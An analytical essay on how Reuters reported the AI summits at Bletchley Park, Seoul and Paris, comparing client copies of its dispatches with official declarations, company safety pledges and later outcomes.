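# Reuters' coverage of the AI safety summits from Bletchley Park to Paris

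## The three summits and how a news agency reports them

Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments met three times, with AI companies and researchers present, to discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park, and the next two were in Seoul and Paris. Reuters, an international news agency, reported on all three. Newspapers and websites reprinted its reports, so many people read Reuters' accounts of the summits without visiting its website.

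| Summit | Dates | Hosts | Format | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Britain | In person | Bletchley Declaration, agreed by 28 countries and the European Union |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Partly virtual | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by sixteen companies |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | In person | Paris statement, with 58 countries signing and the United States and Britain declining |

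The British government focused the Bletchley summit on frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The summit's declaration is not binding. Around the same time, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models. The United States announced its institute about a week after Britain and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

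The Seoul summit was smaller. In April 2024, the Malaysian daily New Straits Times printed a Reuters preview that described it as primarily virtual and as a mini summit ahead of the next in-person gathering. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration on 21 May, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a statement the next day. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration but signed neither Seoul text. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, had promised a summit every six months, but France postponed its summit to 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. The series continued in New Delhi in February 2026.

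### A wholesaler of news

A news agency sells its reports to other organisations, which publish them under their own names. Reuters has done this since 1851, and according to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) it delivered about 3.6 million unique news stories in 2025. Media organisations subscribe to its service, and anyone can read Reuters.com. Banks and funds get Reuters news only through the products of the London Stock Exchange Group, whose contract brings in about 5% of the parent company's revenue, more than any other customer's. Much of what looks odd in Reuters' summit coverage comes from writing for both traders, who want a fact within seconds, and newspapers, which want a finished article that fits the page.

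Reuters' parent company, Thomson Reuters, is listed in Toronto and New York, but the Thomson family controls it through its investment company, Woodbridge, which owns about 70% of the shares. Thomson Reuters sells AI software to lawyers and accountants and put its AI investment for 2024 at more than $200 million, so it has a financial interest in how governments regulate the technology. Reuters' code for its journalists, *Standards & Values*, forbids them to alter coverage to suit the commercial interests of Reuters or its parent.

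That code is based on the Trust Principles, which Reuters and the newspaper associations that then owned it agreed on in 1941. Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles* gives them in full. Under them, Reuters must never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. The company must preserve its integrity, independence and freedom from bias, and Reuters must supply unbiased and reliable news to the media and its other customers. The remaining, more commercial principles require the company to pay due regard to the interests it serves outside the media, and to spare no effort to develop its services and keep its leading position.

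A separate body, the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, guards the principles. It was created in 1984, when Reuters first sold shares to the public, and it holds one special share. If an outsider acquires 15% or more of the voting shares, the company's directors, known as trustees, can in general outvote that owner. They must also consent to any sale of Reuters. Despite the rule against control by one interest, the trustees have irrevocably approved Woodbridge, the 70% owner, for as long as the Thomson family controls it. In return, Woodbridge has agreed to use its votes to support the principles.

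These powers concern ownership and hardly extend to individual articles. The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014) reports that Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, then the trustees' chairman, told a meeting that the trustees do not receive and judge complaints. Anyone who finds a summit report slanted has to complain to Reuters' editors.

Anne Bouverot, a trustee since 2021, led the preparations for the Paris summit on behalf of the French president, according to her entry in Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees*. She became the trustees' deputy chair on 31 December 2025 (Thomson Reuters, 2026). A person with a duty to protect Reuters' independence therefore organised an event that Reuters covered. This does not show that anyone distorted the coverage. The trustees do not edit, and they need meet only twice a year. But they have a right to be consulted when Reuters appoints its editor-in-chief,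 and readers of the Paris reports would reasonably want to know of the connection. Reuters requires journalists who quote officials of Thomson Reuters or its affiliates to state the link, but the wording does not make clear whether this covers a trustee who speaks as a French envoy.

### From alert to client copy

A dispatch is a single news report that an agency sends to the outlets that subscribe to it. On a busy day, the agency soon revises it. Reuters set out its procedure for breaking news in an April 2008 edition of its handbook and again in a February 2012 text, which a blog later reposted as Reuters' *The Drill for Breaking News* (2019). The limits on time and length may have changed by the Bletchley summit, but the sequence of steps explains a good deal about how dispatches change.

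Reuters first sends an alert, a headline in capitals of up to 100 characters, for news that may move a market or interest readers worldwide. A "newsbreak" should follow within 5 to 15 minutes, normally no more than two paragraphs or 100 words. The editing desk pushes for this because websites and newspapers often do not receive the alerts. Within another half hour the reporter files Update 1, at about 200 words, then Update 2, and so on as quotes and reactions come in. Each update has a line under the headline describing what is new. It replaces the previous update on the customer's screen, while the alert and the newsbreak stay. For a large story Reuters may add a "wrapup", which combines several series of updates in up to 800 words.

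Facts can drop out as Reuters updates a story. Reuters told reporters in its 2008 handbook that new updates must retain the factual material of earlier ones, but in the 2012 text it asked only that they keep most of it. Other parts of a dispatch may be older than the news in it, since reporters prepare for scheduled events such as summits by writing the background beforehand and asking sources about likely outcomes.

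The International Fact-Checking Network, which assesses fact-checking organisations against a common code, reproduces Reuters' corrections policy in its *Criteria 6.5*. Under the policy, a "corrected" story fixes an error of substance, a "refile" fixes a typing error, and a "withdrawal" removes a story that cannot be fixed. A line at the top of each gives the reason. When Reuters withdraws a story, its staff ask online customers to take it down. The policy mentions no such request for an ordinary correction, so an outlet that ran the faulty version may well leave it uncorrected.

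Subscribers then cut the story to fit, and the text they reprint is a client copy. Reuters expects these cuts. In its 2008 handbook, it told journalists to put the most important matter first, so that a story would hold together wherever a newspaper's sub-editor ended it. Two people who have read what seems to be the same Reuters story may therefore have read different versions of it, or one version that two outlets edited differently, and usually neither can tell which.

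*AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope* (Coulter and Sandle, 2023), a Reuters dispatch from the end of the Bletchley summit, shows how much copies of a report can differ. The Lincoln Daily News, a local news site in Illinois, carried it on 4 November 2023 with the reporters' names, the London dateline and a credit for the editors. The New Straits Times printed it among its opinion columns, identified the writer only as being from Reuters, and added that the views were the author's own.

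The Malaysian copy also lacks a clause in which Coulter and Sandle report that South Korea and France would both hold summits "next year", though France did not hold its summit that year. It drops the word "unprecedented" from the description of ChatGPT's ability to answer like a human. Bruno Le Maire, the French economy minister, warns against "just one single country" holding all the technology in one copy and "just one country" in the other. A more serious omission concerns Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher whom the summit's hosts had chosen to lead a scientific report on the technology. In the Illinois copy, he "told Reuters" that the risks of open-source AI were a high priority. The New Straits Times reports the remark without saying that he made it to Reuters, so its readers could not tell that Reuters had interviewed him.

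The Malaysian copy has a stray "MSFT.O" after OpenAI's name, the code Reuters uses to link a story to Microsoft's shares. The Illinois copy lacks this code, and Reuters clients published both texts, so the Illinois copy cannot be assumed to be the original. Much of the summit coverage survives in client copies like these, which call for some caution. Where two copies agree on a fact or a quotation, it very probably came from Reuters. But the subscriber may have written the headline, and a sentence missing from one copy is poor evidence that Reuters never wrote it.

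### The forms of report

Most of what Reuters sent out during the summits was short news items, either newsbreaks or early updates. Each reported one event and its source, with a quotation if the reporter had one. An explainer gives the background to an event for readers new to it. The 2008 handbook has no entry called "explainer", but it has entries for the factbox and the question-and-answer piece, which serve a similar purpose.

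An exclusive is a story containing facts that the agency says it obtained before others, such as Reuters' report on who would be in the American delegation to Paris. Exclusives often rely on anonymous sources, which Reuters allows when the information matters to markets or the public and nobody will provide it on the record. A story based on one anonymous source needs special authorisation, and the source must have direct knowledge of the matter.

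The analysis gives the reporter the most freedom. Reuters defined it in its 2008 handbook as a forward-looking piece of up to 800 words on a trend or development, usually pursuing a line of argument from facts or data. It should draw on the writer's expertise but leave out their opinions, which is probably hard in practice. Opinions belong in a column, which carries a notice that the views are not those of Reuters. "AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope", of 4 November 2023, fits the definition of an analysis, although the Illinois copy is not labelled as one. The New Straits Times ran it among its columns with a disclaimer, and so presented Reuters' reporting as one person's opinion. The paper also put the April 2024 preview of the Seoul summit among its columns.

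### What a summit report rests on

The form of a dispatch is only a rough guide to how far a reader can trust a given sentence in it, and the sentence's source is a better one. A single dispatch can mix sentences based on published documents, on what people told reporters, and on the reporters' own judgement.

Claims about documents are the easiest to check. Coulter and Sandle write that 28 nations, including China, signed a statement acknowledging the risks of AI, and anyone can compare this with the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration shows what governments put in writing in November 2023 but gives little indication of whether they meant to act on it.

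An interview with a named person, such as Bengio, shows that he held a view and was willing to stand behind it. When sources are unnamed, readers have to trust Reuters' procedures, at least until later events confirm the story or fail to. In the same dispatch, for example, Coulter and Sandle write that some people suggested the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, had upstaged Sunak by announcing her own government's AI Safety Institute. The only person they name is Nigel Toon, head of the British chip company Graphcore, who made the weaker remark that the timing was "fascinating". Others may have put it more strongly in private. Reuters' rules forbid reporters to cite several sources when they have only one, but readers cannot tell from the article whether the reporters followed that rule.

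Reuters also writes some sentences in its own voice, without attribution. It opens its Bletchley dispatch this way, writing that a global plan for overseeing AI "remains a long way off". Reuters tells its journalists to avoid unattributed opinion in news stories, though it is debatable whether this sentence is opinion or a plain reading of the facts. Either way, it is strong evidence of framing, meaning what a report puts first, whom it quotes and what significance it gives the events. As evidence about the summit, it is as strong as the surrounding facts. These include Britain's preference for light regulation while the European Union was finishing a binding law, and European commissioner Vera Jourova's statement to reporters that she had come to Bletchley to promote that law to the others.

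## Reports based on the declarations and company pledges

When governments or companies released a text at a summit, Reuters' first report was usually a few paragraphs drawn from that text and its press release. These reports contain few outright errors when compared with their sources, but several short paraphrases make an agreement sound firmer than it was.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The website of WTAQ, an American radio station, has an early version of Reuters' item of 1 November 2023, by James and Suleiman. It is three paragraphs and about 95 words long, the length of a newsbreak, and attributes the declaration to "28 countries in total". A later Reuters version, *Britain publishes ‘Bletchley Declaration’ on AI safety*, printed in the Guyanese newspaper Stabroek News, attributes it to 28 countries and the European Union. The later version is right, since the UK government's press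 release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), lists 29 participants, including the EU.

The mistake may well have started in that release. Its first bullet point counts the EU among the 28 countries ("including the US, EU and China"), and the release lists the EU separately from the countries only further down. A reporter on a tight deadline would naturally take the number from the top. The Stabroek News copy has no correction line at the top, so either the newspaper removed it or Reuters changed the number in an ordinary update. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, so the total is now 29 countries and the EU.

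Much of the item is the British government's own account of its summit. One sentence from the government's press release makes up more than a third of the early version. Nearly a third of the later version, which has about 215 words, consists of that sentence and Sunak's remark about a "landmark achievement", also quoted from the release. Most of the rest paraphrases or quotes the declaration. Reuters attributes every quotation but includes no comment from anyone outside the British government. In the first quotation, Britain says the declaration "fulfils key summit objectives", meaning its own objectives for the summit.

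Neither version includes the strongest phrase in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The omission is surprising because the press release quotes the phrase. The later version also loses some of the declaration's caution. Reuters describes an agenda of building "cross-country policies", which sounds like joint policies, but the countries agreed to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries" and added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law.

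A longer Reuters story from the same day has a similar problem. The South China Morning Post ran it as *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), and the Pakistani broadcaster Aaj TV ran it as *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The story opens with China agreeing to work with the United States, the EU and others to "collectively manage" the risk from AI. China did join the declaration, and its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the opening session that Beijing was ready to collaborate more. But the phrase "collectively manage" comes from the British press release and is not in the declaration. In the declaration, the countries resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

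The same story reported that the signatories said they needed to establish "a common approach on oversight". In the declaration, they only note that cooperation on common principles and codes of conduct is relevant "where appropriate". Reporting from Seoul six months later, Reuters also used the host's phrase without attribution, describing the declaration as being about "collectively managing AI risks".

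### Sentience and the summit agenda

The day before the Bletchley summit opened, Coulter (2023), who also co-reported the dispatch from the summit's end, wrote an explainer on who would attend and what they would discuss. Citing "the summit agenda", he wrote that there would be roundtables on future threats. The topics he listed were hackers turning AI systems into weapons, terrorists using them to build bioweapons, and the technology's "potential to gain sentience and wreak havoc on the world".

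The UK government had already published the programme as *AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated 16 October. Its first roundtable, on misuse, covers biosecurity and cybersecurity, so the reference to hackers and terrorists is a fair paraphrase. The programme does not mention sentience, the capacity to feel or experience things. The closest topic is the third roundtable, on whether very advanced AI could lead to "loss of human control and oversight". An AI system could escape control without being sentient, so replacing loss of control with sentience changed the question and made the agenda look more fanciful than it was.

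Coulter may have seen a fuller agenda than the published one, but the chair's statement that the UK government issued for the summit makes this less likely, because it lists misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as the harms participants found particularly pressing.

The explainer also omits the fourth roundtable on risks, which covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Coulter contrasts the EU's concern for human rights with the "so-called existential risks" that dominated much of the British agenda. That reasonably describes the other three roundtables, but readers could not tell that the summit would also discuss the kinds of harm he associates with the EU.

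### The companies' promises in Seoul

The main text from Seoul was a set of company promises, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. Sixteen companies promised that by the summit in France they would publish a safety framework for severe risks. Each company commits to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explains how it will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. It commits not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds.

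Reuters reported the announcement on 21 May 2024, and The Hindu carried the story. The Hindu's version opens by saying that the companies "have committed to safe development of the technology". Only in the fifth paragraph does it report the central promise, that the firms "voluntarily committed" not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. A newspaper that printed only the first four paragraphs would have left out both the promise and the fact that it was voluntary.

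The report again relies on a British government statement, this time including the government's judgement that the agreement was a step up from the first summit. It does not mention that each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". Readers could easily have assumed otherwise, because Reuters quotes Beth Barnes, founder of the AI-testing non-profit METR, on the need for international agreement on "red lines". The report also gives no deadline for the frameworks and omits that the companies reserved the right to change their approaches later if they explained the changes publicly.

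China attended the ministers' meetings at the AI Seoul Summit but did not join their second-day statement, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. Ministers agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risk, including the risk of models evading human oversight. Their agreement was closer to the red lines Barnes wanted than anything the companies had signed.

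Reuters' report of that day covers little of this. It is available in copies from Asharq Al-Awsat, *Summit Host South Korea Says World Must Cooperate on AI Technology* (2024), and Fox News (2024). Both lead with an interview with South Korea's science minister and report a separate pledge by 14 companies on matters such as watermarking AI-generated content. The only thing they report about the ministers is that they discussed cooperation between AI safety institutes. Neither copy mentions the ministerial statement or China.

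In these two Seoul reports, Reuters noted that China had co-signed the Bletchley Declaration and was expected at the ministers' session, but did not report that China stayed out of the agreement. Reuters may have covered the statement in another dispatch.

### What became of the pledges

According to *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, many of the companies had complied with their pledges by the time of the Paris summit. None of them presented its framework there, and they showed new products instead.

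METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were among the four companies that had joined the original sixteen by then, so ten of the sixteen companies in Reuters' report had published a framework. METR's undated companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accounts for the other six.

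| What the company had published | Companies, of the original sixteen |
|---|---|
| Framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Framework with conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Framework with neither condition | Cohere |
| A different kind of document | IBM (summary of existing practices), Samsung (framework for AI on devices) |
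| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Reuters' report named two of the companies that pledged to publish frameworks, Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Both are in the last row. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's expert panel also urged Mistral to publish one.

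A published framework is modest evidence of safer conduct. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found in its November update that the number of companies with such frameworks had more than doubled during the year, but that their effectiveness in practice remained uncertain. One reason appears in the Future of Life Institute's assessment of xAI, which found that the company has thresholds but no procedure that connects crossing one to a decision about deployment.

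The pledge to stop development has held up less well than the pledge to publish safety frameworks. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which predates the Seoul summit, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that drops this commitment.

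Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. They still think that dropping the promise makes the release of a dangerous model more likely, because openly breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. On balance, however, they came to support the change, because they would rather a company be honest about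 its constraints than keep a commitment it would not follow, and because they value the regular risk reports that Anthropic now promises to publish. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and "weakened or voided" is a broad phrase, but Anthropic's own announcement supports that description of its pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, provided that several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms.

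It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment. The text allows companies to change their approaches if they give public reasons, and Anthropic gave reasons at length. But by no longer promising to stop, Anthropic has arguably given up the commitment rather than changed its approach to meeting it. Reuters' sentence on the pledge left out the clause about later changes, so someone who knew the pledge only from that sentence would have had no reason to expect such a change.

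### The statement that two countries did not sign

Reuters' item on the Paris statement is only a few sentences long. *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, is the fullest version. It quotes two of the signatories' six priorities, which are to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and to make it sustainable for people and the planet. It omits the other four, on access to AI, innovation and market concentration, work, and international cooperation.

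The Reuters reports also leave out what the signatories of the Paris statement wrote about the earlier summits. The signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and added that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The companies' frameworks were due by the Paris summit, but the signatories did not mention whether the companies had met that deadline.

The item prudently gives no total for the countries that signed, because published counts range from 57 to 64. The copy of the statement from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also gives 58. A Press Association report, LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, gives 57 because it counts the Vatican separately.

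The higher figures probably come from the copy of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) that the French president's press office issued on 11 February. Its numbered list of signatories runs to 73, with Estonia entered twice and Cambodia missing. The countries are followed by bodies such as the United Nations, a French university and the AI company Hugging Face. The European Commission is number 61, which may explain the "sixty-one countries" in TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025). The Council of Europe is number 64, a figure that appears alongside 60 in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

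Reuters wrote that the United States and Britain "have not signed" the Paris declaration. Other outlets used stronger verbs. Dawn's headline was *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025), although the article begins with "have not signed". The German broadcaster DW ran the headline *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025).

The difference is partly due to timing. In an early version of the Reuters item, Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), neither country had explained why it had not signed. The Pakistani newspaper last updated that copy at 5.34 pm, early afternoon in Paris. In the fuller version, a spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, told reporters that discussions were continuing, and the French presidency expected that more countries might sign in the following hours. At that point, "have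 not signed" was accurate, while "refuse" would have implied a final decision that Britain had not announced.

It was the best wording only briefly. By 4.54 pm, LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), another Press Association report, had given Downing Street's reasons. The government said the statement did not provide enough "practical clarity" on global governance or sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. A spokesman denied that the decision had anything to do with the Americans. From then on, "declined" was accurate for Britain, and the Reuters item was out of date for anyone who read it on a client's website the next day.

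Britain kept to this explanation. Lord Vallance, a minister, repeated it almost word for word in a parliamentary answer two weeks later, and another minister, Twycross (2025), did the same in a letter that July. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the statement and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. This consistency does not settle whether the American decision influenced the British one, since a government that had followed the United States would have had good reason not to admit it.

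The American reasons are even less clear. Reuters wrote that the United States "did not immediately explain" its decision, and the Law Gazette later reported that the US had declined to give its reasons. Vice-President JD Vance's speech that day against "excessive regulation" is the closest to an official explanation. CSIS adds that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

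According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all the EU's member states had voted to endorse the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Reuters could establish from the published text which governments had accepted which words, but its reporters needed sources who knew about the negotiations to find out why two governments had not accepted the statement. Nobody reporting from Seoul in May 2024 could have known whether the companies would keep their promises, which became clear only over the next two years.

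## Reports based on interviews and unnamed sources

Governments seldom announce before a summit who is staying away or whose signatures they still hope to get. Reuters obtained this kind of information before the Seoul and Paris summits by questioning governments and talking to unnamed sources. Some of what those sources said turned out to be right, but some was wrong.

### Turnout in Seoul

On 29 April 2024, about three weeks before the Seoul summit, Coulter (2024) reported that far fewer leaders and ministers were due to attend than had gone to Bletchley Park. He cited "sources familiar with the matter", a description that reveals little more than that there was more than one source. They had probably seen the replies to the invitations, which would suggest that they were officials of the two host governments or people working with them. The report contains no figures from them.

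The rest of his evidence on turnout was on the record. He had asked several governments and organisations whether they would attend, and most answered.

| Party | What it told Reuters in April | What happened in May |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Would not attend | Prime minister joined the leaders' session online; Canada is on the list of participants |
| Netherlands | Would not attend | Not on the list, but signed the ministers' statement |
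| Brazil | Undecided, because of a clash with a G20 event | Not on the list and did not sign |
| Switzerland | Would send an ambassador | On the list |
| United States | Would send representatives, without saying whom | Vice-president joined the leaders' session online |
| European Union | Its three chief tech regulators would not attend, but the EU might | European Commission is on the list; one of its vice-presidents joined online |
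| Google DeepMind | Welcomed the summit but would not confirm attendance | On the list |
| Mozilla | Would not attend, and was focusing on Paris | Not on the list |

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had left Google, also told Reuters that he had declined his invitation because an injury made it hard for him to fly.

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments as participants, including both hosts. All 20 had been at the Bletchley summit, for which the UK government listed 28 governments, including itself. Eight of those are not on the Seoul list: Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. The number of other organisations fell more steeply, with universities, research institutes and civil-society groups going from 46 to nine, and companies and industry bodies from 40 to 18.

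These figures point the same way as Coulter's sources but do not test exactly what they said. The sources were talking about leaders and ministers, and the lists give only the names of governments and organisations. (In January 2024 the UK government told an MP who had asked for the names of the people at Bletchley that a more detailed list would follow.)

The limited evidence on rank supports what the sources said about ministers. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sent its parliamentary vice-minister to the in-person session on 22 May. Photo captions in BTA's *South Korea AI Summit* (2024) identify Germany's representative as a state secretary, and Ukraine sent a deputy minister, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine joins global cooperation on secure AI development*. The Associated Press independently reported in *Seoul AI summit opens with companies including Google,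 Meta, OpenAI* (2024) that the governments and companies sent "less important representatives" than they had sent to Bletchley.

Whether fewer leaders attended depends on whether joining online or sending a video message counts as attending. The leaders' session took place online and lasted an hour and 42 minutes, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session*. Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Singapore were among the countries that took part, but the Japanese and Italian prime ministers contributed by video message. The Italian government's *President Meloni’s video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists Australia's leader among the participants, while the Japanese ministry says that Australia joined only in the outcome document. Coulter had reported that the session would be virtual, so his readers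 could see that a leader might take part without going to Seoul.

The weakest statement about turnout in the dispatch was on the record. Coulter wrote that the Canadian government said it would not be attending. *Champagne, Hinton to skip Korea AI summit; Bengio to participate* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported more narrowly on the same day that Canada's innovation minister would miss the in-person meeting because parliament was sitting that week. Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, joined the leaders' session the day before that meeting and endorsed its declaration, as the Prime Minister of Canada announced. Either a Canadian official gave Reuters an imprecise answer or Reuters shortened a precise one. The EU's answer may have had a similar problem. Two of the three regulators who were not going, Margrethe Vestager and Vera Jourova, were vice-presidents of the Commission. A Commission vice-president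 joined online, but the Italian government does not say which one.

People gave Reuters and Hemmadi mostly practical reasons for the low turnout: an injury, a sitting parliament and a clash with the G20. The organisers had also planned a smaller event. The low turnout therefore does not show a loss of interest in AI safety. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* confirms that attendance was down but considers this normal for a "mini summit", and notes that ten countries and the EU agreed there that their AI safety institutes would work as a network.

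### The American delegation to Paris

On 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit, Reuters reported as an exclusive that the American delegation would include no technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute. The fuller of two copies published by Reuters clients, *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff*, appeared in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld. Reuters cited two people close to Washington's plans for the summit and a third source "briefed on the matter". The first two were well placed to know who was travelling. The third had heard it from someone else, and Reuters does not say whether that person was one of the first two. If so, the third source does not strengthen the story.

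A spokesperson for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy confirmed that two of its members, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan, would join a delegation led by Vance. That fits the sources' account but does not prove it, because the spokesperson did not give a complete list of delegates. The institute and the Commerce and Homeland Security departments had not commented when Reuters published.

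In the exclusive, Reuters wrote in its own voice that the administration had "scrapped plans" for officials of the two departments to attend, and its sources said the institute's staff were among those whose trips had been cancelled. The report therefore presented the staff's absence as the result of a government decision.

The sources cautioned that the U.S. AI Safety Institute's absence probably reflected a Commerce Department still in transition two and a half weeks after Trump's inauguration. The institute, part of the department, had no director at the time. The sources expected the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States chaired, to be in Paris, and thought that American delegates might join its discussions.

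On 7 February, the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran a copy of Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff*. The copy ends after the paragraph about the departments that did not comment, so it omits the sources' warning against reading too much into the staff's absence. A reader of The Star could easily have concluded that the new administration was snubbing the institute. Reuters' sources did not say this, though it might have been true.

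The prediction appears to have been right, although the evidence is thin. CSIS's account of the Paris summit mentions Vance and nobody from the institute, but a few American technicians could have gone unnoticed among more than 1,000 participants.

CSIS heard widespread rumours in Paris that the US AI Safety Institute would soon drop the word "safety" from its name, as its British counterpart did a few days after the summit. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) confirmed the rumours on 3 June, announcing that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In it, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations".

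The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and kept much of its predecessor's work. It was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

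Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) argued that the name marked a shift from reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competitiveness. The department's list of tasks gives some support to both views. The centre continued to test dangerous capabilities, but the government now also expected it to defend American companies against foreign rules.

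In October 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that federal agencies were by then using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, though some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

The cancelled trips may have been an early sign of what the department decided four months later. But the sources' explanation is also plausible. A department that had not yet decided what to do with the institute would have had little reason to send its staff to Paris. Reuters accurately wrote only that the administration's plans for the institute "remain unclear".

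### What the organisers expected from Paris

By 8 February 2025 Reuters had also published a preview of the Paris summit, which the Cyprus Mail carried. The preview's main sources were people involved in the summit, who spoke on condition of anonymity. Reuters also quoted an unnamed official of the French presidency, though readers at least knew whose position that official represented. The White House did not respond.

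The people involved told Reuters that negotiators were working on a non-binding communiqué to be signed by the United States, China and others, and that it would be a big achievement if they got it. They would not describe the text or say whether anyone disagreed with it. China signed the Paris statement and the United States did not. The sources had spoken conditionally, and Reuters itself wrote that it was "less clear" whether the United States would reach consensus with the others, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast.

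It is more of a problem that the sources said nothing about the text, so readers learned what the talks might achieve but not what stood in the way. The EU's member states had already endorsed the statement, so a version that governments could approve existed by the time the Cyprus Mail ran the preview. People close to the talks very probably knew what it contained, and perhaps which passages the Americans disliked.

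Second, Reuters' sources expected that philanthropies and businesses would probably commit an initial $500 million to public-interest AI projects around the world, "going up to $2.5 billion over five years". The resulting fund is a foundation named Current AI. Its *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) puts the initial sum at $400 million, a fifth less than the sources had expected. The sources may have counted on a contribution that did not arrive in time, or they may have rounded up.

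The reports were also wrong, or incomplete, about who would pay for the fund. Reuters had described it as private money, but the French government was among the funders, alongside Google, Salesforce and several foundations. Inquirer's *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership*, a report by the French agency AFP, also names Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria.

The $2.5 billion figure was correct as a fundraising target. Fortune (2025) reported that the foundation eventually hoped to raise that amount over five years, and the MacArthur Foundation, one of the funders, says the same. Reuters wrote that donors "are expected to commit" the first sum, then gave the second as if it were part of the same commitment. Someone skimming the preview could have concluded that donors were about to commit $2.5 billion.

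The French official made a vaguer prediction that proved more accurate, telling Reuters that France's nuclear power was an asset for data centres and that there would "most likely" be announcements about it. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron promoted that power supply with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", and France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, according to CSIS.

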